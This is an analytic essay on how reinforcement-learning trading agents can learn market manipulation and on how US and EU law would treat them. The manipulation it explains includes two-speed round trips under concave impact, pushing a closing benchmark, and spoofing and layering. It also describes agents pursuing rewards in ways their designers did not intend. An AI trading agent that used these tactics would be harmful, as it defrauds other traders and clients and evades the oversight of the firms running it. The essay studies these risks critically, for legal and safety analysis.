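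The legal status of such trading is unsettled in the United States. According to *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and Glosten, 2018), federal courts disagree on whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation, and academics disagree on whether manipulation is even possible in principle. A learning agent can learn any sequence of trades that earns reward, even while both questions remain open.

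### Round trips with an expected profit

A round trip is a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding. In 2004 Huberman and Stanzl gave a formal definition of a round trip that pays, often called dynamic arbitrage. Let v be the amount bought in each step, negative for a sale, and let X be the cash left after T steps. Dynamic arbitrage exists if some schedule satisfies

v₁ + v₂ + … + v_T = 0 and E[X] > 0

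The profit only has to be positive on average, so a single round trip may lose money. If prices have no trend of their own, this average profit can only come from the trader's market impact.

Whether such a schedule exists depends on how permanent impact grows with the size of a trade. Suppose the price is 100.00, each purchase of one share permanently raises it by one cent, and every trade fills halfway between the price before and the price after. A trader buys four shares one at a time, at 100.005, 100.015, 100.025 and 100.035, for an average of 100.02, which leaves the price at 100.04. If impact is linear, selling all four at once lowers the price by four cents to 100.00, so the sale fills at 100.02 and the trader makes no profit.

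Now suppose impact is concave, meaning that a trade four times as large moves the price less than four times as far. If impact grows with the square root of size, the sale of four shares lowers the price by only two cents and fills at 100.03. The trader earns one cent a share, and the price stays two cents higher even though the trader holds no shares. The trick also works in reverse, by selling slowly and buying everything back at once.

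### The two-speed strategy

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, built a market with this weakness and asked whether a learning agent would find it. As in Macrì and Lillo's earlier study, there are no other traders and two equations set the price:

new price = previous price + θ × sign(v) × |v|^δ + noise

price paid = previous price + κv

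Here θ is the size of the permanent impact, δ is its exponent and κ is the temporary impact (in the earlier study, κ stood for the permanent impact). Permanent impact is linear when δ is 1 and concave when δ is smaller.

With linear impact, the expected profit of any round trip in this model simplifies to

E[X] = (θ/2 − κ) × (v₁² + v₂² + … + v_T²)

Tsaknaki and colleagues set θ to 0.0001 and κ to 0.0003. The first bracket is then −0.00025, so every round trip loses money on average, whatever its timing. However, their exponent of 0.1 makes price impact extremely concave, so a trade ten times as large moves the price only 26 per cent further.

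The simplest way to exploit this is to buy slowly and sell quickly. The trader buys α units in each of the first n steps and sells the whole holding in equal parts over the remaining T − n steps. The expected profit is Aα^(1+δ) − Bα², where

A = (nθ/2) × [(n + 1) − (T − n − 1) × (n/(T − n))^δ]

B = κ × [n + n²/(T − n)]

The first term is the gain from permanent impact and the second is the cost of temporary impact. As α shrinks, the cost falls faster than the gain, so whenever A is positive there is some trade small enough to be profitable. The best size is

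α = [(1 + δ)A / 2B]^(1/(1−δ))

Over 21 steps, the most profitable split is 18 purchases followed by three sales. A is then 0.01495 and B is 0.0378, so the trader buys 0.184 units a step and then sells 1.10 units a step. The purchases lift the price by 0.00152. The trader buys at an average of 0.00077 above the starting price and sells at an average of 0.00109 above it, for an expected profit of 0.00104 on a holding of 3.3 units.

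This profit depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, the best two-speed strategy earns about 0.00006, less than a seventeenth as much. The profit also depends on the price impact being permanent. If the impact fades, the early purchases will have lost much of their effect before the sale. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite many empirical studies in which the immediate impact of single trades is concave, but they leave fading impact for further work.

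### What the learning agent earned

The learning agent observes its holding, the time and the price, but has no information about the impact equations. At each step it can buy or sell up to 15 units. It learns by deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method in which the actor outputs a single trade size instead of probabilities. It explores by adding random noise to that size, and the noise shrinks as training goes on. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent on 500 simulated round trips and tested it on 1,000 more.

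They compared it with a method that is given the correct form of the equations but has to estimate the three coefficients. This method fits the coefficients by regression on 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, each split into equal slices, and then computes the best round trip with a numerical optimiser. Two benchmarks, the two-speed strategy and the best schedule the optimiser could find, use the true coefficients. The table gives average test profits in ten-thousandths.

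| Volatility | Two-speed, true coefficients | Optimiser, true coefficients | Optimiser, fitted on 500 orders | Optimiser, fitted on 5,000 orders | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0168 | 32 | 48 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 11 |
| 0.003 | 14 | 25 | −2,562 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.002 | 13 | 23 | −1,071 | 13 | 5 |

The learning agent's profit was statistically significant at volatilities of 0.003 (p = 0.01) and 0.002 (p = 0.001), but not at 0.0168 (p = 0.40). At 0.002 the fitted model did better when trained on 5,000 orders, ten times the agent's training data. With 500 orders it lost heavily at every volatility, probably because the optimiser treats its estimates as exact. If it underestimates temporary impact, it trades far too much, and the cost of that impact grows with the square of the trade's size.

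At 0.003, Tsaknaki and colleagues also describe the two-speed strategy and the model fitted on 5,000 orders as significantly profitable. But they report a p-value of 0.07 for the two-speed strategy, and the fitted model's profit differed significantly from zero in 5 per cent of 100 repetitions, about what chance alone would produce.

The lack of a statistically significant profit at a volatility of 0.0168 is little reassurance. The formula for expected profit does not include volatility, so the two-speed strategy earns 0.00104 on average in all three markets, and the differences between 32, 14 and 13 in the table are due to chance. Higher volatility only makes the profit harder to detect. At the highest volatility, the learning agent would need roughly 35,000 test runs, rather than 1,000, for a profit of its size to be statistically significant.

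That noise still makes it hard to learn on an exchange. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the volatility level of 0.0168 from Microsoft shares in April 2018 and chose the impact coefficients to match published ratios of impact to volatility. The two markets where the agent's profit was significant have less than a fifth of that volatility. At the realistic level, the agent's profit on one round trip has a standard deviation of 0.0434, almost a hundred times its expected value, and each attempt costs real money.

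### How much of this the agent discovered

After training, the agent bought in each of the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last one. This looks like manipulation that the agent worked out for itself, but the reward casts doubt on that. The printed reward for each step is

r = Sv − κv²

where S is the price and v is positive for a purchase. A buyer pays out Sv, so this formula counts money spent as money earned. Tsaknaki and colleagues themselves trace the direction of trade to it, since the trade that maximises the reward in a single step is a purchase, v = S/2κ. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first.

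The exercise requires the agent to end with no holding, so if it buys at every step because buying earns reward, it has to make one large sale at the last step. In this market, making many small trades in one direction and then one large trade back is profitable, whether the agent buys or sells first. An agent could therefore arrive at this pattern without having learned anything about concave impact.

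Over a complete round trip, the printed rewards add up to minus the temporary cost minus the impact profit, so the agent is penalised for the profit it was supposed to find. The reversed formula, which the paper gives as a variation, sums to the cash earned. But training used a discount factor of 0.99, so a payment 20 steps later counts for only 82 per cent as much. Even with the reversed formula, the agent therefore gains by selling early and buying back late, whether or not its trades move the price.

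The formula does not explain the size of the trades. At any price above 0.009, it favours buying the maximum of 15 units in each step, and a round trip of that size would lose about 28 on average. The agent traded far less. The standard deviation of its test profits implies that it bought about 0.05 units a step, which should earn 0.00045, close to the maximum of 0.00051 for a round trip of this shape. Either something else in the training led the agent to trade in small amounts, or the code differs from the printed formula.

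The paper reports no control experiment in a market with linear impact, where no round trip is profitable. An agent that had learned to exploit concavity should stop trading in such a market. If it still bought for 20 steps and sold in the last, its behaviour would come from the reward and the rules. The study is good evidence that an agent can end up with a profitable manipulative schedule without knowing the market's equations, but without this control it is much weaker evidence that the agent found the schedule because it was profitable.

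### If the agent may only sell

Nobody asks an execution agent for a round trip. The client gives it an order in one direction, and this changes the calculation completely.

In the same model, suppose an agent has 3.3 units to sell and may not buy. Each sale lowers the price of the remaining units and incurs temporary impact, so no choice of timing can raise the agent's average price above the arrival price. Timing still affects cost because impact is concave, which means a small sale lowers the price nearly as much as a large one. Selling equal slices over all 21 steps costs 0.00290, while selling the same amount in five steps costs 0.00129. The agent therefore learns to sell in fewer, larger pieces, which is ordinary execution.

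If the agent is also allowed to buy, it can raise the price before it sells. Suppose it buys 0.01 units in each of 16 steps, a total of about 5 per cent of the order, and then sells everything in the last five steps. The table compares the expected result, relative to the arrival price, with that of a plain sale in five steps.

| Exponent of permanent impact | Sell in five steps | Buy a little first, then sell |
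|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.00129 | +0.00203 |
| 0.5 | −0.00119 | −0.00075 |
| 1 (linear) | −0.00109 | −0.00114 |

The gain is larger than in a round trip that starts with no holdings, because the higher price applies to the client's 3.3 units as well as to the few the agent bought. At an impact exponent of 0.1, the agent beats the arrival price, though it is hard to believe such tiny purchases could move a real market this much. At 0.5, the purchases still cut the cost of the sale by more than a third, but with linear impact they raise it.

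The reward here is plain implementation shortfall, which a designer would not expect to encourage manipulation. The agent has the opportunity to manipulate the price because it can both buy and sell. Cheridito and Weiss's agent can only sell, so it could not manipulate the price in this way whatever its reward.

A ban on trades in the opposite direction may not be enough if one agent works for several clients. Suppose client A wants to buy 3.3 units, client B wants to sell 3.3, and training rewards the agent for minimizing their total shortfall. The agent can still use the two-speed strategy by buying slowly for A over 18 steps and then selling quickly for B at the raised price. Together the clients come out 0.00104 ahead of the arrival price. But A pays 0.00255 above the arrival price, about twice the excess it would have paid in a five-step purchase. B receives 0.00359 above the arrival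 price, whereas a five-step sale on its own would have brought B 0.00129 less than the arrival price. Each client's order contains only trades in the right direction, so checking the orders separately would not reveal anything wrong.

### Holdings tied to a benchmark

A trader who owns something else tied to the price can profit from moving it even without concave impact. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, a published price calculated from trades in a set period, such as the last minutes of the day. Suppose a trader holds contracts equivalent to 50,000 shares that settle at the closing price. If buying 5,000 shares near the close raises that price by five cents, the trader pays 250 dollars more for the shares but gains 2,500 dollars on the contracts.

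If price impact is linear, the gain on the contracts is proportional to the number of shares bought, while the cost grows with the square of that number. Ignoring fees and minimum trade sizes, an agent with any outside holding can therefore profit from a small enough purchase. A larger holding makes larger purchases profitable.

This situation is common in derivatives markets. Zhang (2019) observes that the volume of contracts settled on a benchmark is often much larger than the volume of trades used to calculate it, so a relatively small amount of trading can affect a large amount of money. The danger is greatest where the underlying market is thin. According to Chicago Booth's *The Two Big Strategic Mistakes That Investors Make*, the S&P 500 is an unlikely target because it is very liquid, while fraud can flourish in more obscure indexes. Regulators limit the size of contract positions,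 but Zhang says in the same article that they do not know at what size the incentive to manipulate becomes too large.

*An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (2019), by Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, studies this incentive in a simulated market. One trader has outside holdings whose value depends on a benchmark, while the many background traders are unaffected by it. All of them trade by simple rules with a large random element. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (2022), from the same group, uses the same setup to study a manipulator that learns and its effect on the welfare of the market's participants.

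In both studies, the experimenters created the incentive to manipulate by including the manipulator's outside holdings in its payoff. An execution agent's reward normally doesn't include outside holdings, and the agent has no information about what else the bank or the client owns. But it can acquire a similar incentive by accident if its reward compares its trades with a price that those trades help to set.

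Suppose an agent has to buy 10,000 shares and its performance is measured against the closing price. By the last minute it has bought 8,000 at an average of 50.02. It can buy the other 2,000 gently or aggressively.

| | Gentle finish | Aggressive finish |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the last 2,000 shares | 50.035 | 50.06 |
| Closing price | 50.04 | 50.08 |
| Total paid for 10,000 shares | 500,230 | 500,280 |
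| Value of 10,000 shares at the closing price | 500,400 | 500,800 |
| Apparent saving against the close | 170 | 520 |

With the aggressive finish, the shares cost 50 dollars more and the apparent saving rises by 350 dollars. If the client pays whatever the shares cost, the agent has raised its score by making the client pay more. If the broker has instead promised the client the closing price, the broker keeps the difference as a real profit at the client's expense. The broker's commitment to deliver shares at the close then works like the contracts in the earlier example.

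An agent trained in a replay simulator would not learn to move the closing price it is measured against, because the recorded price stays the same whatever the agent buys. It could learn to do so in a reactive simulator or from live results. A more realistic simulator therefore helps an agent learn how its trades affect liquidity, but also lets it learn to move its own benchmark. Implementation shortfall avoids the problem, because the arrival price is fixed before the agent's first trade.

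The designer of a benchmark can reduce the incentive to manipulate it too. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2014) works out how best to calculate a benchmark from the trades of people whose profits depend on it. Among other difficulties, it considers that the benchmark's administrator may be unable to detect or deter traders who split their trades strategically. Execution agents routinely split trades for legitimate reasons, so a pattern of many small purchases would hardly distinguish a manipulator.

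### Speculators and trend followers

In all the examples so far, the price moves mechanically when the agent trades. It can also move because other people react. Positive-feedback investors buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A speculator who buys early can set off their buying and then sell to them at a higher price.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) traces the idea that rational speculators may amplify such behaviour to De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann. It derives a similar result for learning agents that trade with an automated market maker, a formula that quotes prices in place of an order book. Tsaknaki and colleagues describe a 2020 simulation study by Mizuta in which a genetic algorithm, a method that improves strategies by repeated variation and selection, discovered by itself how to buy, let trend followers push the price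 up, and sell.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) models a market with a few large, informed speculators, positive-feedback investors, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct prices. The speculators can trade aggressively in the same direction until a bubble forms, then unwind their positions together. They can also create a negative bubble by selling first.

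Two obstacles make this harder than ordinary collusion. The first is what Dou calls time inconsistency. If three speculators have pushed a price from 50 to 60 and planned to sell tomorrow, each would now prefer to sell today, before the other two bring the price down, so the plan may collapse just when it becomes valuable. The second is weak punishment. If one speculator doesn't buy its share, no large bubble forms, and the others then have difficulty penalising it.

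In Dou's simulations, speculators trained by reinforcement learning came to coordinate without communicating, using rules triggered by the price. When feedback trading was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and exploited them, which made the market much more fragile.

These agents had explicit planning modules, which let them anticipate how today's trade would change tomorrow's market. Goldstein (2026), presenting the work at a European Central Bank forum, contrasts this with the "reactive" Q-learning in an earlier study, *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji. In that study, AI speculators learned to keep profits above the competitive level by trading less aggressively against each other, which reduced liquidity and made prices less informative. The planning agents traded more aggressively together, which raised volatility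 and produced crash-like reversals.

This finding does not apply directly to execution agents. A speculator decides whether to trade, in which direction and how long to hold, while an execution agent has an order with a fixed direction and size, and usually a deadline. A speculator can also gain by attracting trend followers, but if an execution agent's first purchases attract them, it pays more for the rest of the order. An agent rewarded for low shortfall therefore has a reason to avoid starting a trend.

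That protection weakens in the same cases as before. If an agent with shares to buy is also allowed to sell, it could sell a few first, wait for trend followers to push the price down, and then buy at the lower price. An agent judged against the closing price may benefit from trend followers near the end of the day, because their buying raises the benchmark for the whole order when the agent has only a few shares left to buy.

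## Spoofing and layering in law, and what acting unknowingly means

Displaying an order can move the price even if it never trades, as the 60 lots for sale did in Cheridito and Weiss's simulated market. A seller could exploit this by displaying a large buy order. Other traders may take it for real demand and raise their bids. The seller then sells at the higher price and cancels the buy order before anyone trades against it.

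Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. Layering is spoofing with several orders at successive prices. For example, layered sell orders above the best ask can make a fall in price look likely. Other sellers then lower their prices and the trader who placed the orders buys more cheaply, as Milbank's *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets* explains.

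Cancelling an order is not suspicious in itself. An execution agent may cancel a limit order because the price has moved away or the deadline is close, so a law against spoofing must distinguish these cancellations from deceptive ones. The distinction depends mainly on what a person intended in the United States, and mainly on the signal the orders gave to the market under the European civil rules.

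### Futures: the intent to cancel

The US Congress banned spoofing in futures and other derivatives in 2010. Section 4c(a)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act contains the ban and defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer ..." (text from FindLaw).

The CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013) explains how the futures regulator would apply this definition. A spoofer must act with some degree of intent "beyond recklessness", so the ban does not cover reckless, negligent or accidental conduct. A trader who cancels an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade is not spoofing. But a partial fill does not prove good faith, because the trader may have meant to cancel the whole order and been too slow. To distinguish spoofing from legitimate cancellation, the CFTC looks at market conditions and the trader's pattern of orders, including how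 often they trade.

Firms in the industry had asked for a narrower test, and some wanted the CFTC to be required to prove that the trader also meant to mislead others and profit from it. The CFTC refused to require manipulative intent because the statute doesn't. The relevant intent is therefore only what the trader meant to happen to the order.

The same subsection has two other bans with different mental standards. One forbids "violating" bids and offers, such as by buying above the lowest available price, and its text does not mention intent. The other forbids intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading in the closing period, when the settlement price is set. The CFTC defines recklessness as a departure from ordinary care so extreme that the person was almost certainly aware of it.

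The agent in the previous section pushed up the closing price it was measured against. If that agent traded futures, its firm could violate the closing-period ban through recklessness alone, though a large effect on the settlement price would not be enough to prove it. The CFTC does not normally object when a trader buys every offer in the book, so an agent does not break these rules merely by opening a liquidity gap this way.

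### Shares: the purpose of inducing others

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the main provision aimed specifically at share manipulation. It covers a series of transactions that creates actual or apparent active trading, or that raises or lowers the price, if the person's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. This state-of-mind test is more demanding than the one for futures, because the person must want other traders to react.

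The word "transactions" doesn't fit spoofing well, since the large orders seldom trade, but authorities use the provision against spoofers, along with the general ban on fraud in section 10(b). King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement* lists both as current law and adds that every case requires proof that an individual intended to cancel before execution.

### Europe: false or misleading signals

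Article 15 of the EU Market Abuse Regulation forbids market manipulation and attempts at it, and Article 12 defines manipulation. Under Article 12(1)(a), manipulation includes any order, transaction or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that fixes the price at an abnormal or artificial level. The person responsible has a defence if they had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator has accepted. Article 12(2) applies the definition explicitly to algorithmic trading and to cancelled orders.

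This part of the definition does not mention intent or knowledge. Elsewhere in the same article, someone who spreads false information or submits false benchmark data is a manipulator only if they knew, or ought to have known, that it was false. The drafters evidently knew how to include a mental element, but they did not require one for orders.

Intent still affects the consequences. Regulators have to consider a person's degree of responsibility when setting a penalty, and a separate EU directive requires countries to make manipulation a crime at least when it is serious and intentional. The United Kingdom kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, with essentially the same civil definition. Its criminal offence, in section 90 of the Financial Services Act 2012, requires that the person intended to create a misleading impression.

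The civil test may not avoid intent altogether. A large buy order signals that somebody is willing to buy at that price. If the trader was willing and later changed their mind, the signal was true when they placed the order. Deciding whether a human trader's signal was false may therefore involve asking what the trader meant to do.

An investigator can test a trained agent more directly by running its policy in a simulator, letting sellers approach its buy orders and seeing whether it leaves the orders in place. If it withdraws them whenever they are about to trade, the orders signalled demand that did not exist. The test doesn't require a theory of the agent's mind, but it does require the version of the policy that was trading at the time and a simulator realistic enough to provoke the same behaviour.

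### Three ways of not knowing

Saying that a learning agent spoofs "unknowingly" may mean that the agent has no concept of deceiving anyone, that its developer did not foresee the behaviour, or that the firm did not detect it. Each of these has a quite different legal effect.

The laws apply to people and companies, so the agent's lack of a guilty mind does not determine whether the people who run it broke them. An agent trained on implementation shortfall learns which actions reduce cost without having to represent what other traders believe. A simple program that someone has deliberately written to spoof does not have to represent those beliefs either, and nobody would accept that as a defence.

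What the developer foresaw matters a great deal in the United States, because if nobody expected the agent to place orders and withdraw them before they could trade, it is hard to find anyone who intended it. Under the European civil definition, what the developer foresaw affects the penalty much more than the finding of manipulation.

The US spoofing ban requires intent, so a firm does not violate it merely by failing to detect the pattern, even if its monitoring was careless. But that failure may break a different rule. In the EU, for example, firms that professionally arrange or execute trades must have systems to detect and report suspicious orders, so poor detection can be a breach.

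A developer's knowledge can change while the agent is trading. A developer who did not foresee the behaviour in January but reads the order log in March can no longer claim ignorance about orders the agent places in April.

### Three identical order logs

Suppose three order logs are identical to the millisecond. The best bid is 50.00 and the best ask is 50.02. Each log begins with an order to sell 100 units at 50.03, followed by buy orders for 500 units each at 49.98, 49.99 and 50.00. Other traders respond to the apparent demand by buying, and one of them takes the 100 units at 50.03. A fifth of a second later, all three buy orders are cancelled. This pattern occurs 400 times in a month. The sell order trades in 60 per cent of cases, while only 1 per cent of the buy orders trade.

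A human trader produced the first log. She told a colleague in writing that she had placed the buy orders to attract buyers and that she would cancel the orders.

A learning agent produced the second. Its reward was implementation shortfall, and it was allowed to place both buy and sell orders. The firm checked only its average costs, so nobody saw the pattern.

The third log also comes from a learning agent, but its developer examined the orders after a week. She understood that the buy orders attracted other buyers, found that costs rose when she removed those orders, and left the agent running.

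The table applies each law to each log, treating the units as futures or shares as needed. The legal texts do not address learned strategies directly, so the entries for the two agents are my best reading of them.

| Law | Human spoofer | Agent nobody inspected | Agent the developer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| US futures: spoofing ban | Violation | Probably no violation | Probably a violation after the first week |
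| US shares: section 9(a)(2) | Violation | Probably no violation | Probably a violation after the first week |
| EU and UK: civil rules | Manipulation | Probably manipulation by the firm | Manipulation |
| EU and UK: criminal offences | Probably a crime | Probably no crime | Possibly a crime after the first week |

The human's message makes her intent easy to prove. Without it, a prosecutor would have to rely on the log, which is identical in all three cases and therefore can't establish intent by itself. The log may still be strong evidence against a human, because it is hard to think of another reason for a person to do this 400 times.

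American and European civil law differ on the uninspected agent. The other traders saw the same misleading orders as in the first case, which is what matters under Article 12. But nobody intended to cancel the orders or to induce anyone to trade. Even if the firm was reckless to launch an agent with so little testing, recklessness is not enough under the CFTC's reading of the spoofing ban.

This changes if the firm avoided inspecting the agent because it suspected what it would find. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that a person may count as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The court distinguished this wilful blindness from recklessness. It is uncertain whether wilful blindness could also count as intent to cancel, since knowing that something will happen is not quite the same as intending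 it.

The developer who kept the agent might rely on the same distinction, since she never chose to place or cancel any particular order and only knew that the agent would. I think this defence is weak. The buy orders almost never traded, so they could reduce costs only by influencing other traders. By keeping them for their effect on costs, she adopted that influence as her purpose. Her defence would be stronger if she had seen only that the agent reduced costs and not understood why.

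Her knowledge doesn't reach backwards. During the first week, her agent was in the same legal position as the uninspected one.

### How prosecutors proved intent in Coscia

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person federally prosecuted under the spoofing ban. Judge Ripple set out the evidence in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the appeals court decision that upheld his conviction. Coscia had commissioned his trading programs from a programmer, and they did not learn from experience, so the case shows how prosecutors establish intent when a person has specified a program's behaviour.

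In one sequence, Coscia offered a few copper contracts at a price quoted as 32755, above the market. His program then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750. The apparent demand attracted a buyer, and Coscia sold five contracts at his price. He then reversed the scheme, bidding 32750 for five contracts and placing sell orders for 184 contracts at 32770 and then 32765. He bought the five contracts at the lower price, and the program cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia repeated it tens of thousands of times over roughly ten weeks in 2011 and made 1.4 million dollars.

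The programmer, Jeremiah Park, told the jury that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The large orders were designed to avoid trading. The program cancelled them if a set time passed (usually milliseconds), if part of a large order traded, or if the small order traded completely. Cancelling after a partial fill is especially damaging, because someone who really wants to buy has no obvious reason to withdraw as soon as a seller appears.

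Coscia's trading results matched the design of his programs. On the Intercontinental Exchange, about 52 per cent of his 6,782 small orders traded, compared with 0.5 per cent of his 24,814 large ones. An exchange official testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size with a single cancellation rate. The charges concerned trading on a different exchange, but the jury heard these figures as evidence of how the programs worked.

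Coscia said that his orders were real and that anyone could have traded against them. He had noticed from watching the screen that more trading took place when one side of the market was larger, and he built a program around this. When asked why only the large orders had rules to avoid being filled, he answered that this was "just how it was programmed". The jury convicted him on all counts, and he received three years in prison.

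A learning agent could discover the same regularity from order book data and learn to cancel in the same circumstances, although no line of code would contain the rule. An investigator could recover much of this evidence by running the policy on test cases, such as one where a large order has just partly traded. The difference in fill rates would also be visible in the log.

At the appeal hearing, Judge Ripple pointed to the programmer's testimony as critical to showing Coscia's intention, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Spoofing Decision Buoys Gov't Crackdown* (2017). With a learned policy, there would be no conversation about a decoy for a programmer to describe. Testing the policy can show that it treats its large orders as decoys, but not that any person wanted it to.

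### The argument that intent-based law fails

Many legal scholars and lawyers think that learned strategies expose a gap in the law. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. Market manipulation is unlawful only if a person intended it.
2. An agent rewarded only for profit can learn a manipulative strategy by itself.
3. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot have the required intent.
4. It is possible that nobody at the firm intended the strategy or knew about it.
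5. Therefore an agent can manipulate a market without anyone having broken the law.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, Rauterberg (2025) identifies intent and a manipulative act as the two main requirements of US securities law on manipulation. His claim about learning relies on benchmark experiments he conducted with Barr, Shearer and Wellman, in which agents rewarded only for profit learned to trade at a loss to shift a benchmark. He thinks intent may be difficult to prove in theory as well as in practice.

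Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, emphasises the absence of a human decision-maker. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) reports his argument that manipulation doctrine has always been built around an actor who intends to mislead. In a September Law360 article, Hall (2026) writes that securities law often assumes an identifiable person who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control of what followed.

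Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argued in 2021 that opaque trading strategies can undermine market abuse laws that rely on intent and causation. Their point is partly about evidence, because even if somebody at the firm knew what the agent would do, a neural network contains no readable instruction that links the behaviour to that person. In *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, Azzutti (2024) distinguished autonomous misconduct by an AI system from deliberate misuse by humans and from traditional unintended consequences. Coscia's case was deliberate misuse, and the agent nobody inspected is an example of autonomous misconduct.

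The argument is valid, but its first premise is too broad. It fits the US spoofing ban, section 9(a)(2) and the European criminal offences, but not the EU's civil definition, under which the firm with the uninspected agent has probably manipulated the market. Although that definition has no explicit intent requirement, Azzutti still finds gaps in the EU's rules and recommends a clearer definition based on harm.

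The evidence for the second premise comes mostly from simulations. Rauterberg cites his group's experiments, and Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an article that cites academic studies. Joseph Hall's articles from summer 2026 treated a system that develops its own manipulative strategy as a hypothetical. If any regulator has brought a case over a learned policy, it has not become a standard example in this literature. The usual example of algorithmic spoofing is Coscia's case, in which intent was unusually easy to find.

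In the thought experiment, the developer who read the log became liable and the firm that never looked did not. If the spoofing ban were the only applicable rule, a firm could therefore reduce its legal risk by inspecting its agents less, which worries me more than the occasional unpunished accident.

### Inferring intent from what people built and kept

One reply is that courts rarely have direct access to anyone's intentions, so they infer them from what people did. The people behind a learning agent choose its reward and permitted actions, decide which tests to run, and compare several trained versions before deploying one. Records of these decisions could partly serve the purpose that the programmer's testimony served in Coscia's case.

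Permission to trade on both sides is weak evidence, since an agent may have legitimate reasons to do so. The evidence would be much stronger if a firm had two versions of an agent with similar costs in ordinary trading and chose the one that saved more by displaying and then withdrawing large orders. The developer in the third log made a choice of this kind.

This reply works when somebody knew about the behaviour, but it helps little when nobody inspected the agent. A prosecutor could show that the developers ought to have expected spoofing because published experiments had warned of it. That would establish negligence or perhaps recklessness, but the spoofing ban requires more. Peterson and Nolette note in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) that federal authorities have expressed confidence in their existing powers. They question that confidence, particularly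 for criminal law, where the required mental state (scienter) matters most.

### Failure to supervise

Regulators can also bring charges other than manipulation. In US futures markets, CFTC Regulation 166.3 requires registered firms to supervise their business diligently, and a firm can break this rule without intending any harm. US securities brokers have similar duties, and European firms must test their algorithms and be able to stop them.

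Under these rules, the firm with the uninspected agent has a serious problem. It looked only at average costs for a month, while its agent placed 1,200 large orders and traded on about twelve of them. A supervisor could have found this with a simple comparison of fill rates. The duty to supervise also counteracts the incentive not to look, because inspecting less weakens the firm's defence.

A supervision charge does not establish that the firm manipulated the market, and the penalty may be smaller. The charge also fails if the firm supervised the agent properly but still missed the pattern. In that case, there may be no one liable in the United States, even though other traders have lost money. This will be acceptable to people who think punishment requires fault, but not to those mainly concerned with protecting the market.

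### Managers and the complexity they choose

In his May 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined a trading agent called Flo that profits by predicting what other traders will do. He worried that Flo might learn to amplify market shocks because it earned more in unstable markets, and that this might stay hidden until a shock occurred. He was giving his own views, and he presented this as a possible future risk, not something he had observed.

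Hall argues that using an opaque model is a choice. A firm may explain its neural network with a simplified account of what the network does, but several different networks can fit the same account. If the firm's network behaves differently from the account, Hall thinks the manager cannot use the account as an excuse. The manager could have used a simpler model, and so is responsible for any harm the difference causes.

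I find this persuasive as a principle about who should bear the risk. The firm benefits from the complex model and is the only party that can test it beforehand. The principle is also a reply to the claim that nobody made the relevant decision, because somebody decided to use a model they could not fully predict.

Hall's principle does not establish intent, however. A manager who accepts the risk of unpredictable behaviour has not intended to cancel particular orders, just as someone who hires a reckless driver has not intended an accident. The principle fits the supervision rules and the European civil regime, and Hall refers to the UK's market abuse rules when he discusses how regulators deal with harmful incentives. It could not support a spoofing charge under the US futures ban unless the law changed.

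Hall also suggested training agents to follow the regulatory rule book, then testing whether they value compliance itself or have merely learned not to get caught. For now, he saw less danger in using deep learning to find trading signals and putting them into simpler, more predictable algorithms.

### Changing the mental standard

Some reformers would rather change the law than broaden the meaning of intent. In December 2023, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which did not pass in that Congress. As Rauterberg describes it, the bill would have removed the intent requirement in US securities law for people who deploy AI systems, making them liable for the systems' violations unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Rauterberg considers this essentially a negligence standard.

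Under such a rule, the agent nobody inspected would no longer escape section 9(a)(2), at least if a court could define a violation without intent. That would be hard, because any trader who buys a large block of shares raises the price and may lead others to buy, and under section 9(a)(2) only the trader's purpose makes this manipulation. Without purpose, the rule needs another way to separate manipulation from ordinary market impact, such as a test of misleading signals like Europe's.

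The defence of reasonable steps would also need a definition of which steps count as reasonable. For the 400 sequences in the thought experiment, comparing the fill rates of large and small orders would have been an obvious and easy precaution. But if an agent spoofed less regularly, with orders of similar size that sometimes traded, a careful firm might run the same comparison and find nothing.

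## When a profit-seeking agent learns to spoof

The two learning agents in the thought experiment are invented. Whether a real agent would produce such an order log depends first on whether misleading orders are profitable. Several researchers have worked this out for simulated traders, mostly market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell and earn the spread between their two prices.

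### How a large bid helps a sale

A trader who offers shares at the best ask instead of sending a market order saves the spread, but the offer may not fill. A large bid from the same trader makes a fill more likely because it makes the book look buy-heavy. Some traders then expect the price to rise and send market buy orders, one of which may fill the offer. Spoofing can therefore be profitable even if the price does not move.

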